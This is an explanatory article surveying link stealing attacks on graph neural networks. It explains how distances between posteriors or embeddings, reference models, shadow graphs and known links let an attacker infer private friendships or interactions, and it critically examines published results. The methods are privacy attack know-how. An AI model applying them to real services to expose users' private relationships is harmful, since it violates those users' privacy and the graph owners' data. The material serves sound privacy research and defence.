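# Link stealing attacks on graph neural networks: inferring whether two users are connected from a model's outputs

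## Graph neural networks, their outputs and the attacker

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that makes predictions about the members, or nodes, of a network, such as the users of a social platform, from each member's own attributes and those of its neighbours. In a link stealing attack, the attacker can see the numbers the model returns for two users but not the friendships behind them, and uses those numbers to guess whether the two are friends. He, Jia and colleagues (2020) proposed the first attacks of this kind in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*. Researchers now routinely use them to test models. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats link inference as one of three basic privacy threats, along with inferring a node's label and inferring whether a node was used in training.

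### Graphs, attributes and labels

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links, each joining two nodes. In the Twitch data from *Multi-scale Attributed Node Embedding* (2019), the nodes are users of the streaming platform and the links are mutual friendships. Each user has attributes (games liked, location and streaming habits) and a label that records whether the streamer uses explicit language. The model's task is to predict this label.

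Citation networks have the same form. Cora, probably the most familiar test graph in the field, has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citations as links. A paper's attributes record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is one of seven classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignored the direction of the citations, gave their model the labels of only 20 papers per class, about 5% of the papers, and had it predict the rest.

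The adjacency matrix $A$ records all the links in a graph, with entry $A_{ij}$ equal to 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants to recover this matrix.

Links are useful for prediction because they are rarely random. Friends tend to share politics or age, and papers mostly cite papers from their own area. This tendency is called homophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the share of links that join two nodes with the same label, which is 0.81 for Cora. *Twitch Gamers* (2021) found that people who broadcast in English, German or French are more likely to have links to people who broadcast in the same language. The opposite tendency, heterophily, is less common in the test graphs but does occur in practice. Most people in a dating network connect with the opposite gender, and fraudsters in online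 shopping connect to accomplices more than to other fraudsters. In Texas, a graph with 183 nodes, the share of same-label links is 0.11.

### Message passing

A GNN builds up its picture of a node in layers. In each layer every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, combines those messages with one of its own, and turns the result into a new list of numbers that represents the node from then on. This is message passing. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the version that most of the attack papers study, and its rule for one layer is

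$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the nodes' representations after $l$ layers. $H^{(0)}$ is the table of node attributes. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from every node to itself, so that each layer also uses the node's own representation. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix containing each node's number of links, including the extra one. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

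The matrix form hides how simple the step is. For a single node $i$ it reads

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over $i$ and its neighbours, and $\tilde{d}$ is a node's link count from $\tilde{D}$. So a node's new representation is a weighted sum of its neighbours' old ones and its own. Take a user with three friends, whose count is therefore 4. Her own row enters with weight 1/4. A friend who has eight friends (count 9) enters with weight 1/√36, or 1/6, while a friend who knows nobody but her (count 2) enters with 1/√8, about 0.35. Popular friends count for less.

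One layer mixes information from a node's friends into its representation, and a second layer adds information from its friends' friends. Models usually stop at two layers because with more, the representations of different nodes start to become alike. Every layer uses $\tilde{A}$, so removing one link from it will generally change the output for the nodes at both ends.

A GNN's outputs for two linked nodes tend to be alike for two reasons. The first is homophily, meaning that the nodes were already similar before the model processed them. The second is averaging. Zhu and colleagues point out that the GCN's way of mixing makes neighbours' final representations similar whatever their original attributes. An attacker can use both kinds of similarity, though only the second results from the model's use of the link itself.

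The same averaging can also make predictions much less accurate. On artificial graphs where a tenth of the links joined nodes of the same class, Zhu and colleagues measured 37% accuracy for the GCN and 75% for a plain neural network that ignored the links. When seven tenths of the links joined nodes of the same class, the GCN reached 85% and the plain network 72%. Other architectures mix a node's information less with that of its neighbours. GraphSAGE, for example, keeps a node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours, and it reached 73% on the graphs where the GCN reached 37%.

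### What the model gives out

After the last layer, a GNN that classifies nodes converts each row into probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. It uses the softmax function, which exponentiates the numbers in the row and divides each result by the sum of the results. The resulting list is the node's posterior, which has two entries for a Twitch user and seven for a Cora paper. It is a little surprising that so few numbers reveal anything about links.

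An embedding is a longer list of numbers, the internal representation from which the model derives the posterior. Organisations also have reasons to share embeddings. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), which introduced GraphSAGE, describes embeddings as inputs that other systems use to classify nodes, cluster them or predict links. Those systems may obtain the embeddings from a service or a static repository. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) separates attackers who hold published embeddings from attackers who query a GNN over the internet.

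The queries an attacker can make depend on how the model is used. Kipf and Welling's GCN is transductive, meaning that every node and link is present during training and the model predicts only for those nodes. To get a prediction, someone sends only the node's identifier, and the posterior they receive already reflects the node's complete neighbourhood. Hamilton and colleagues designed an inductive model for graphs that constantly gain new nodes, such as Reddit posts or YouTube videos. It learns a general way to combine a node's attributes with its neighbours', which it can apply to nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. For example, it could be trained on Spanish Twitch users and run on German ones.

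When a graph neural network is used inductively, someone has to supply the links of the new nodes, and two papers differ on who does. In *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021), the model's owner keeps the graph up to date and looks up the links. The person querying the model sends only attributes, and the attack targets links among the new nodes. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024), the person querying the model must also send as much of the neighbourhood as they know, which may be none. The attack targets links in the graph on which the owner trained the model. The suspected link is never part of the query, so any trace of it can only be in the trained weights. This makes the second attack harder, and results from one design do not carry over to the other.

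### The attack and the people who might carry it out

He et al. define an attack in which an attacker with black-box access to a GNN tries to decide whether two nodes in the target graph (the private graph whose links are at stake) are linked. The attacker may also have further knowledge, such as a few of the links or a similar graph to practise on.

A black-box attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs, while a white-box attacker can also see inside it. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) notes that any attack that works with black-box access also works with white-box access, so a successful black-box attack is more worrying. He et al. leave out the white-box case on the grounds that a GNN's architecture often contains the graph, so an attacker who has the architecture already has the links. That seems right for an attacker with full access to a GCN. It is less clear for one who obtains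 only some of the hidden layers, and *Beyond Homophily* develops attacks for that case.

Link stealing is related to membership inference, defined in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), in which an attacker with black-box access to a model tries to determine whether a given record was in its training data. In link stealing, the attacker may already know that two records were in the training data, and tries to determine whether they were connected there.

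The attacker could be a company that receives a model's predictions as part of its work. "Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks" (He et al.) gives the hypothetical example of a social network that uses another company's tool to train a GNN for detecting fake accounts. To debug or refine the tool, the social network sends the vendor the predictions for some of its users. The vendor never receives a list of friendships, but the predictions depend partly on them. Departments of one organisation that share predictions with each other are in much the same position.

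Wu, Long and colleagues start from a case they say they met in industry. An international internet company wants to train one model on data from two of its divisions. One division, which they call Alice, holds the friendships, and the other, Bob, holds user attributes drawn from activity on its own product. Privacy concerns prevent Alice from sharing the friendships with Bob. Instead, Bob sends Alice attributes and labels, Alice trains a GNN on these and her links, and Bob gets an interface where he can submit the attributes of further users and receive scores for every class. They mention Facebook as a comparable case, where the advertising department has public attributes and a different department holds the social network. The malicious Bob in their attack is hypothetical.

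Bob has more power than the vendor. The vendor gets whatever the platform chooses to send, whereas Bob chooses the inputs and can query the model about the same users repeatedly, making small changes each time. Wu, He and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, as is the assumption of an owner who knows every link among those users. Their own attacker is an ordinary customer of a prediction service who collects attributes from public social media profiles and queries the model once per node.

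If a link is exposed, a company or department with no right to the information learns about a relationship that the users kept private. The users' attributes may already be public, as in the Facebook example, where only the friendships are secret. The graph's owner can also lose commercially. Establishing whether two molecules interact takes expensive laboratory experiments, and a graph of such interactions may be worth more than the model trained on it. Anyone who can reconstruct its links through a prediction service gets the results of those experiments for the price of the queries.

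### Measuring a guess

Attackers usually score every pair of nodes, for instance by how alike the two outputs are, and call a pair linked if its score passes a threshold. Precision is the share of guessed links that are real. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real links that the attacker finds. The false positive rate is the share of unlinked pairs that the attacker wrongly calls linked. All three depend on the threshold, and an attacker with only posteriors has to set it by hand. Mainly for this reason, He and colleagues report AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

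AUC is more usefully read as the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked one. Suppose three linked pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three unlinked pairs score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives nine comparisons between a linked and an unlinked pair. The linked pairs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher in all six of theirs. The linked pair at 0.4 scores higher than the unlinked pair at 0.2, lower than the one at 0.7 and the same as the one at 0.4. A tie counts as half a win, following the formula in *A comparative study of similarity-based and GNN-based link prediction approaches* (2020), so the AUC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

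With a threshold of 0.5, the same attacker would label three pairs as connected, two of them correctly, for a precision and recall of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/3. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, and precision rises to 1. The AUC stays at 0.83.

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so that figure is a natural target when removing information from a model. *Lethe* (2026), a study of methods for making a trained GNN forget particular links, runs a link stealing attack on the forgotten links and treats an AUC of 0.5 as a sign that the posteriors no longer reveal them.

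AUC does not depend on density, the share of all possible pairs that are linked. This matters because only about one pair in 675 is linked in Cora, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce several wrong guesses for every right one.

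## Guessing links by comparing two nodes' outputs

The simplest attack uses only the model's outputs. The attacker queries the model about users $u$ and $v$, computes a distance between the two posteriors, and predicts a link if the distance is small. He et al. call this Attack-0. It is the only one of their eight attacks in which the attacker has no node attributes, no known links and no other graph to train on. It requires no training, so anyone who has the posteriors can run it in a few lines of code.

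### Which distance

Write $f(u)$ for the posterior of node $u$. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two lists of probabilities:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{f(u)\cdot f(v)}{\|f(u)\|_2\,\|f(v)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the class-by-class products of the two lists, and the denominator is the product of their Euclidean lengths. For posteriors, the result ranges from 0, when the lists point in the same direction, to 1, when no class has nonzero probability in both.

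Correlation distance is the same formula after subtracting from each list its own average, $\overline{f(u)}$:

$$d_{\mathrm{corr}}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{(f(u)-\overline{f(u)})\cdot(f(v)-\overline{f(v)})}{\|f(u)-\overline{f(u)}\|_2\,\|f(v)-\overline{f(v)}\|_2}.$$

A posterior sums to 1, so with $k$ classes its average is always $1/k$. Correlation distance subtracts this average, so it compares how the two nodes' posteriors differ from a uniform posterior, which gives every class the same probability. This can matter a lot when the model is unsure. For example, the posteriors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a cosine distance of 0.24, which looks fairly close, but a correlation distance of 1.93, where the maximum is 2.

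With only two classes, as for the Twitch users, the correlation distance between two users' outputs is 0 if the model favours the same class for both and 2 if it does not, so it gives no information beyond the predicted labels.

He and colleagues also tried six other distances:

- Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between the two lists.
- Squared Euclidean distance.
- Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences.
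- Chebyshev distance, the largest single difference.
- Bray–Curtis distance, which is Manhattan distance divided by the sum of all the entries.
- Canberra distance, which divides each class's difference by that class's total before adding up.

The eight distances give at most six different rankings of the node pairs, and so at most six different AUCs. Squared Euclidean distance ranks the pairs in the same order as Euclidean distance, and the Bray–Curtis distance between two posteriors is always half their Manhattan distance.

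### Four users in a chain

A small example shows where the similarity comes from. Four users form a chain of friends, A–B–C–D. Each has a single attribute that nobody else has, so the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between any two users' attribute lists is 0. A simplified GNN, without the weights and non-linear function of a real one, replaces each user's list with the plain average of their own and their friends' lists.

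A has one friend, so A's new list is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). B has two friends, so B's is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The products of matching entries add up to 1/3, and the lists have lengths $\sqrt{1/2}$ and $\sqrt{1/3}$, so their cosine similarity is 0.82. The other pairs work the same way, and each further layer averages the new lists again.

| Pair | Linked | No layers | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
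|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | yes | 0 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| B–C | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| C–D | yes | 0 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| A–C | no | 0 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| B–D | no | 0 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| A–D | no | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

These users had nothing in common, so all of the similarity comes from the averaging. At every number of layers in the table, every linked pair scores higher than every unlinked pair, so an attacker who ranked the pairs by score would have an AUC of 1.

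The gap between the least similar linked pair and the most similar unlinked pair shrinks, though, from 0.26 after one layer to 0.19 after two and 0.13 after three. A and C are not friends, but both are friends with B, so each layer gives them more information in common. The best threshold also changes with the number of layers. A threshold of 0.5 separates the pairs perfectly after one layer, but after two it wrongly links A with C and B with D. An attacker who does not know how many layers the model has therefore cannot use a calculation like this one to choose the threshold.

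### The test on eight graphs

In a real model, the softmax reduces each node's output to a few probabilities, and the nodes' attributes are already related. To test whether the signal is still detectable, He and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN, with 16 numbers per node in the hidden layer, on eight public graphs. Three were citation networks (Citeseer, Cora and Pubmed) and five were chemical (AIDS, COX2, DHFR, ENZYMES and PROTEINS_full). They gave the model the labels of a random 10% of the nodes.

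The dataset for the attacks contains every linked pair in the graph and an equal number of unlinked pairs drawn at random. Half of these pairs were used to train the attacks that need training, and all the attacks were tested on the other half. Half the test pairs are therefore links, a far larger share than in a real network. A later section discusses what this conceals.

Correlation distance did best on all eight graphs, followed by cosine distance, and Canberra distance did worst. On Citeseer their AUCs were 0.959, 0.946 and 0.801. He et al. point out that correlation and cosine distance are the only metrics tested that measure an angle. Canberra distance probably did worst partly because it divides the difference in each class by the sum of the two nodes' probabilities for that class. A difference between 0.001 and 0.01 in a class the model has nearly ruled out therefore counts about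 four times as much as a difference between 0.6 and 0.9 in the class it favours.

The table gives the results for correlation distance, with precision and recall at a threshold that the next part explains. The last column is the false positive rate, calculated from precision and recall. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, it equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Graph | Type | AUC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
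|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | citation | 0.959 | 0.788 | 0.991 | 0.27 |
| Cora | citation | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.966 | 0.28 |
| Pubmed | citation | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.965 | 0.43 |
| COX2 | chemical | 0.867 | 0.523 | 0.987 | 0.90 |
| PROTEINS_full | chemical | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| DHFR | chemical | 0.765 | 0.555 | 0.977 | 0.78 |
| AIDS | chemical | 0.691 | 0.524 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| ENZYMES | chemical | 0.630 | 0.501 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

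(The paper's running text gives 0.635 for ENZYMES.) The attack is strong on the citation graphs and ranges from good to poor on the chemical ones. Among the citation graphs, it is weakest on Pubmed, which has three classes, compared with six for Citeseer and seven for Cora. This is consistent with shorter posteriors revealing less, but three graphs are too few to establish it.

It is unclear what a link represents in some of the chemical graphs. He et al. describe each node as a molecule and each link as an interaction between two molecules. *GCL-Leak* (Wang and Wang, 2024) takes its prepared ENZYMES and COX2 files from He et al. but describes the nodes as atoms and the links as chemical bonds. If the nodes are atoms, these links are not secrets that anyone paid a laboratory to find, and the results only show how well the method works on graphs with that structure.

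A high AUC also does not show that the attacker has detected the links themselves. An attacker on Cora who knew only the papers' true labels could score a pair 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. About 81% of linked pairs have matching labels. If the seven classes were of equal size, about 14% of randomly chosen unlinked pairs would match too, and the AUC would be (1 + 0.81 − 0.14)/2, or about 0.83. Cora's classes are unequal, which lowers this a little. Attack-0 did better, at 0.929, but a good part of its success on Cora could come from recognising that two papers are about the same subject.

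On Pubmed, too, most of the attack's power comes from telling close pairs from distant ones. He and colleagues took the half of the pairs with the smallest correlation distances, sorted them into bands by distance, and computed the AUC in each band. It was 0.608 for distances up to 0.01, 0.535 for the next band, and then 0.407 and 0.399, which are worse than guessing. They conclude that the attack works better on pairs with lower distances, which is true, but even the best band's AUC is far below the overall 0.874. Among pairs that are already close, distance does little to identify which are linked.

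### Choosing a threshold without any known links

An attacker with only posteriors has no known links to calibrate a distance threshold against. He and colleagues suggest K-means, a standard method for sorting numbers into groups, as an alternative to setting the threshold by hand. The attacker computes the distances for a set of pairs and uses K-means to split them into two groups. The method starts with two centres, assigns each distance to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The attacker then guesses that the pairs in the group with the smaller average distance are linked. With a single distance per pair, this amounts to setting the threshold halfway between the two averages.

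On Citeseer this found 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of its guesses were right. It hardly worked on the chemical graphs, where it called almost every pair linked. Recall there is therefore close to 1, but precision is near 0.5, which is what an attacker would get on this test by calling every pair linked. On ENZYMES the method did call every pair linked, to within rounding.

The distances rank pairs about equally well on COX2 and Pubmed, with AUCs of 0.867 and 0.874, yet K-means wrongly linked 90% of the unlinked pairs on COX2 and 43% on Pubmed. A different threshold would have worked much better on COX2. K-means splits the distances into two clusters, but these may not match the linked and unlinked pairs. An attacker who knows a few real links, or has a similar graph to practise on, can choose a better threshold, which is one reason extra knowledge helps so much.

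### Rebuilding a graph from released embeddings

An attacker who has the nodes' embeddings can make the same comparison with more numbers per node. In *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) aimed to rebuild the target graph's whole adjacency matrix from embeddings its owner had released.

Their attacker also has an auxiliary graph, a separate part of the same network whose links are known. A GCN encoder turns this graph into embeddings $\Psi$, and a decoder scores every pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings, $A_{rec} = \Psi\Psi^{T}$. Training reduces the squared difference $\|A - A_{rec}\|_2^2$ between the true links $A$ and these scores. The attacker then applies the decoder to the released embeddings of the target graph.

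In practice, the method is close to a similarity attack with a different measure of similarity, though Duddu and colleagues present it as more general than Attack-0. As they describe it, the decoder has no weights of its own, so training changes only the encoder, which the attacker does not use on the target. The attacker therefore only computes the dot product of two released embeddings.

On the part of the network held out for testing, the AUC was 0.65 for Cora, 0.65 for Citeseer and 0.94 for Pubmed, and precision was 0.722, 0.778 and 0.95 respectively. When the attacker knew half of the target graph, the AUC rose to 0.76 on Cora and 0.779 on Citeseer but barely changed on Pubmed.

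Duddu and colleagues also report the attacker's accuracy on individual pairs, which was 93.39% for Citeseer, 90.73% for Cora and 57.28% for Pubmed. The datasets rank in the opposite order by AUC. They compare the accuracies with a baseline of 50%, which implies a balanced test, but on a balanced test the accuracies and AUCs cannot both be right for the same scores. An attacker who classifies 93% of a balanced set correctly at some threshold must have an AUC of at least 0.87, and Citeseer's AUC was 0.65. Perhaps the accuracy was measured on the full table of pairs, nearly all of which are unlinked, so that an attacker who always guesses "unlinked" is almost always right. The AUCs are safer to rely on, and by that measure the attack is only modestly effective on Cora and Citeseer.

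Other decoders can do better if they are given some of the target's links. *Measuring the Privacy Leakage via Graph Reconstruction Attacks on Simplicial Neural Networks* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a decoder with weights on a model's outputs and the links the attacker already knew. It reached an AUC of 0.883 on Citeseer and 0.890 on Cora from the outputs of a GCN, and 0.922 and 0.964 from those of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The strongest pairwise attack of He and colleagues scored 0.980 and 0.964 in the same comparison, though it had the advantage of knowing every node's attributes. Even so, rebuilding the whole matrix at once has no obvious advantage over scoring pairs one by one.

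The attacker in *Finding MNEMON* (2022) has only the matrix of node embeddings and never interacts with the model that produced them, but still recovers links with what the paper calls decent accuracy.

According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a method called DeepWalking Backwards reconstructs a graph from its embeddings well enough to keep its communities, but individual links and the density of triangles may be lost. The rebuilt graph can therefore help someone study the groups in a network and still be wrong about whether two particular users know each other.

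### Embeddings learned without labels

Organisations often share embeddings learned without labels, since these serve many purposes. *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2023) tested four such methods. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and treats them as sentences, so that nodes that appear near each other on walks get similar embeddings. Node2vec does the same with walks biased towards nearby or distant nodes. LINE learns directly from linked pairs. The graph autoencoder (GAE) uses a GCN encoder to learn embeddings whose dot products reproduce the adjacency matrix.

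The attacker in this setting is one of several companies that pool embeddings to build combined profiles of their users. Many people log in to different apps with the same Google account, so the attacker can tell which user each embedding belongs to. The friendships inside another company's app are meant to stay private.

Their simplest attack uses no training data. For each pair of nodes, it computes the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance of the two embeddings, then sorts the pairs into two groups with K-means, as He and colleagues did with posteriors. A second version trains a classifier on the same three numbers, using a shadow graph, a separate graph that the attacker already has. In the results below, the shadow graph came from the same network as the target. LastFm is a social network with 7,624 users and 27,806 mutual follows. All tests used equal numbers of linked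 and unlinked pairs.

| Embedding method | LastFm: K-means accuracy | LastFm: AUC with shadow graph | LastFm: recall at 1% false positives | Cora: K-means accuracy | Cora: AUC with shadow graph | Cora: recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| node2vec | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| DeepWalk | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| LINE | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
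| GAE | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The K-means column gives the accuracy on the pairs that formed the groups. Accuracy on new pairs was slightly lower.

LINE leaks far more than the other three methods. On Cora, an attacker who wrongly links 1% of the unlinked pairs finds 99% of the real links with LINE but only 12% to 24% with the others, even though their AUCs are respectable.

Wang and Wang's explanation is that LINE's embeddings preserve only direct links, while the random-walk methods also preserve similarity between nodes several steps apart. To test this, they varied how many steps the other three methods covered. Attack accuracy was highest when the embeddings captured only immediate neighbours, fell most when they also included neighbours of neighbours, and in most cases stayed level after that. Likewise, in the chain of four users, the gap narrowed as the averaging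 reached further. Longer embeddings also leaked more, over sizes from 32 to 256 numbers per node.

Wang and Wang's K-means attack was less accurate in every setting when they ran it on the two embeddings side by side, without computing similarities first.

They also report AUC gains of up to 0.41 over the method of Duddu and colleagues, but the LINE results behind the largest gains are inconsistent. On Cora, they give the older attack a recall of 0.95 at a false positive rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.60, but that recall at that rate implies an AUC of at least 0.94. One of the two figures must be wrong, and the LINE comparison is best ignored until it is clear which. For the other three embedding methods, the new attack's lead is smaller, between 0.03 and 0.21.

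### When the model trains on altered copies

Comparing embeddings gets harder when the model is trained on graphs whose links have been deliberately changed. Graph contrastive learning makes many copies of the graph, called augmented views, with some links deleted or added, and trains the model to give each node similar embeddings in all of them. In a federated version, several organisations keep their own graphs and send only the embeddings of their views to a central server, which combines them. The attacker in *GCL-Leak* is that server, which sees the embeddings from every view and the model's inner workings. This makes it a white-box attack, unlike the others in this section.

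Guessing links is difficult here because a pair linked in the true graph may be unlinked in some views. Wang and Wang plotted the similarities and could not tell from them whether a pair was linked in a given view, which makes sense, since the model is trained to ignore such changes. The similarities partly separated pairs that were linked in the true graph from pairs that were not, but the two groups overlapped a lot. The separation became clear only when they kept just the views in which the pair had the same status as in the true graph.

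The server cannot sort the target graph's views this way, because it would already need to know which nodes are linked. It can sort the views of its own shadow graph, whose links it knows. It runs the shadow graph through the model and, for each pair of nodes, keeps only the similarities from views that don't change whether the pair is linked. It then trains a classifier on these similarities. For a pair in the target graph, it picks views at random, computes the same similarities and passes them to the classifier.

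The attack classified 83% to 100% of pairs correctly across three graphs and four contrastive models, with AUCs from 0.84 to 1. A simpler attack, which set a threshold for each of three similarity measures and took a majority vote, was 4 to 22 percentage points less accurate but still well above chance.

No single measure of similarity was reliable. On Cora, cosine similarity alone gave an accuracy of 0.93 against the model GRACE and 0.59 against the model GCA, while the dot product gave 0.73 and 0.79, respectively. Euclidean distance gave only 0.58 against both, and distances that ignore angles had also done worse than other measures in the 2020 tests on posteriors. Combining cosine similarity with the dot product gave 1.00 against GRACE and 0.97 against GCA.

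These figures are less reliable than they look, for two reasons. The paper describes the unlinked test pairs as links held out from the graph, but its counts use every link in the graph as a linked pair, which leaves none to hold out, so it is unclear what the attacker was distinguishing. Also, the strictest measure, recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ranged from 0.067 to 0.545. Cora had only 1,628 unlinked test pairs, so this rate allows a single false positive there, and recall could vary widely between runs.

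The attack improved as the server received more views, and in most settings it weakened as the model altered more of the links in each view. If an organisation sends a server hundreds of slightly altered copies, the server can in effect average out the alterations.

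## What an attacker gains from knowing more

An attacker often knows something besides the model's outputs. Users post their attributes publicly, some friendships are visible to anyone who looks, and a rival company may have a social network of its own. He and colleagues divide this extra knowledge into three kinds:

- the attributes of the target graph's nodes, along with the labels of a few of them
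- a partial graph, meaning some of the target graph's links
- a shadow dataset, meaning a separate graph with its own attributes and labels, on which the attacker can practise

The attacker may have or lack each of the three kinds of knowledge, which gives eight combinations, each with its own attack. Attack-0 uses none of this knowledge and only compares posteriors, and Attack-7 uses all three kinds.

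### Attributes and the reference model

An attacker who has the attributes but no links (Attack-2) can train a reference model, an ordinary neural network that predicts a node's label from its own attributes and ignores the graph. Its predictions show how similar two nodes would look without message passing. If the nodes are linked, the GNN should bring their posteriors closer together than the reference model does. This suggests the score

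$$s(u,v) = d\big(f(u),f(v)\big) - d\big(g(u),g(v)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the GNN's posteriors, $g$ gives the reference model's, and $d$ is a distance. A low score points to a link. Suppose two users have little in common, and their posteriors are 0.8 apart under the reference model but only 0.3 apart under the GNN. They score −0.5. Two users with nearly identical attributes might be 0.1 apart under both models and score 0. Attack-0 would rank the nearly identical users as likelier friends, and the subtraction reverses that order.

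This score was not the best on any of the eight graphs. He et al. compared it with three plain distances: between the GNN's posteriors, between the reference model's posteriors, and between the attributes. The distance between attributes did best on all five chemical graphs and one citation graph, and the distance between the GNN's posteriors did best on the other two citation graphs. A likely reason is that the subtraction removes the similarity due to homophily, which is good evidence of a link. Removing it makes sense for measuring what the model leaked, but not for an attacker who only wants to guess correctly.

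On six of the eight graphs, the best version of Attack-2 uses only the distance between node attributes, which an attacker can compute without the GNN. Its success there is therefore not evidence that the model leaks links. On Citeseer, however, posteriors alone gave an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.878 for attributes alone.

### Training on known links

An attacker who knows some of the links (Attack-3) can train a classifier on them and does not have to pick a distance and a threshold by hand. He and colleagues used a small neural network as the classifier. For each pair, it receives:

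- the eight distances between the two posteriors
- the average, product, absolute difference and squared difference of the two nodes' probabilities for each class
- the same four operations on the entropies of the two posteriors.

Entropy, $-\sum_i f_i(u)\log f_i(u)$, measures how unsure the model is about a node. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The four operations give the same result whichever node comes first, which is appropriate because friendships have no direction. On Citeseer, which has six classes, each pair gives 8 + 24 + 4 = 36 numbers.

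The per-class values contributed most to the classifier's accuracy, followed by the distances. A distance treats agreement on every class the same way, whereas a classifier given separate values for each class can learn that two papers in a narrow field are more likely to cite each other than two papers in a broad one.

Attack-3 reached AUCs from 0.882 on ENZYMES to 0.973 on Citeseer. It also solved the threshold problem. On COX2, the trained classifier found 92% of the links and wrongly linked about 17% of the unlinked pairs, compared with 90% for the K-means method. The attacker knew half of all the links in the graph, which is a lot, although He and colleagues report that training set size made little difference.

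### Practising on another graph

In Attack-1, the attacker has a shadow dataset but no links from the target graph. They train their own GNN on the shadow graph and query it for posteriors. Because they know every link in the shadow graph, they can use these posteriors to train a classifier that predicts whether two nodes are connected. They then apply the classifier to the target model's posteriors.

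The two graphs usually have different numbers of classes, and a classifier built to take seven probabilities per node cannot take three. He and colleagues therefore drop the class-by-class numbers and keep the eight distances and four entropy features, which gives 12 numbers for every pair of nodes regardless of the number of classes.

This makes the inputs the same length but not fully comparable. The Canberra distance, for example, can be as large as the number of classes, and the maximum entropy also grows with that number, so a value that is extreme in a graph with two classes may be ordinary in one with seven.

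The other attacks combine these methods. Attack-5, Attack-6 and Attack-7 also use distances between attributes and the same kinds of features from the reference model's posteriors. The table gives the AUC of each attack against a two-layer GCN. It omits Attack-2 because He and colleagues plot most of its results without printing the numbers.

| Attack | Extra knowledge | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | AIDS | COX2 | DHFR | ENZYMES | PROTEINS_full |
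|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.874 | 0.691 | 0.867 | 0.765 | 0.630 | 0.815 |
| 1 | shadow | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.823 |
| 3 | links | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.882 | 0.958 |
| 4 | links, shadow | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.763 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.867 |
| 5 | attributes, shadow | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.875 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.685 | 0.981 |
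| 6 | attributes, links | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| 7 | all three | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.925 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.698 | 0.993 |

Knowing some of the graph's links helps an attacker more than other extra knowledge does, especially when the model's posteriors alone reveal little. On the AIDS dataset, known links raise the attack's AUC from 0.691 to 0.961. On Citeseer, even the strongest attack has an AUC only 0.022 higher than an attack that uses the posteriors alone.

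A shadow dataset helps an attacker least, and the table overstates its value. For each attack that uses one, the table shows the best result among the seven other graphs, but a real attacker could not know in advance which graph would work best. On Citeseer, Attack-1 reached 0.965 with Cora as the shadow but 0.801 with AIDS, far below the 0.959 reached without a shadow. Attack-1 beat plain correlation distance in only 17 of the 56 pairings of a target with a shadow.

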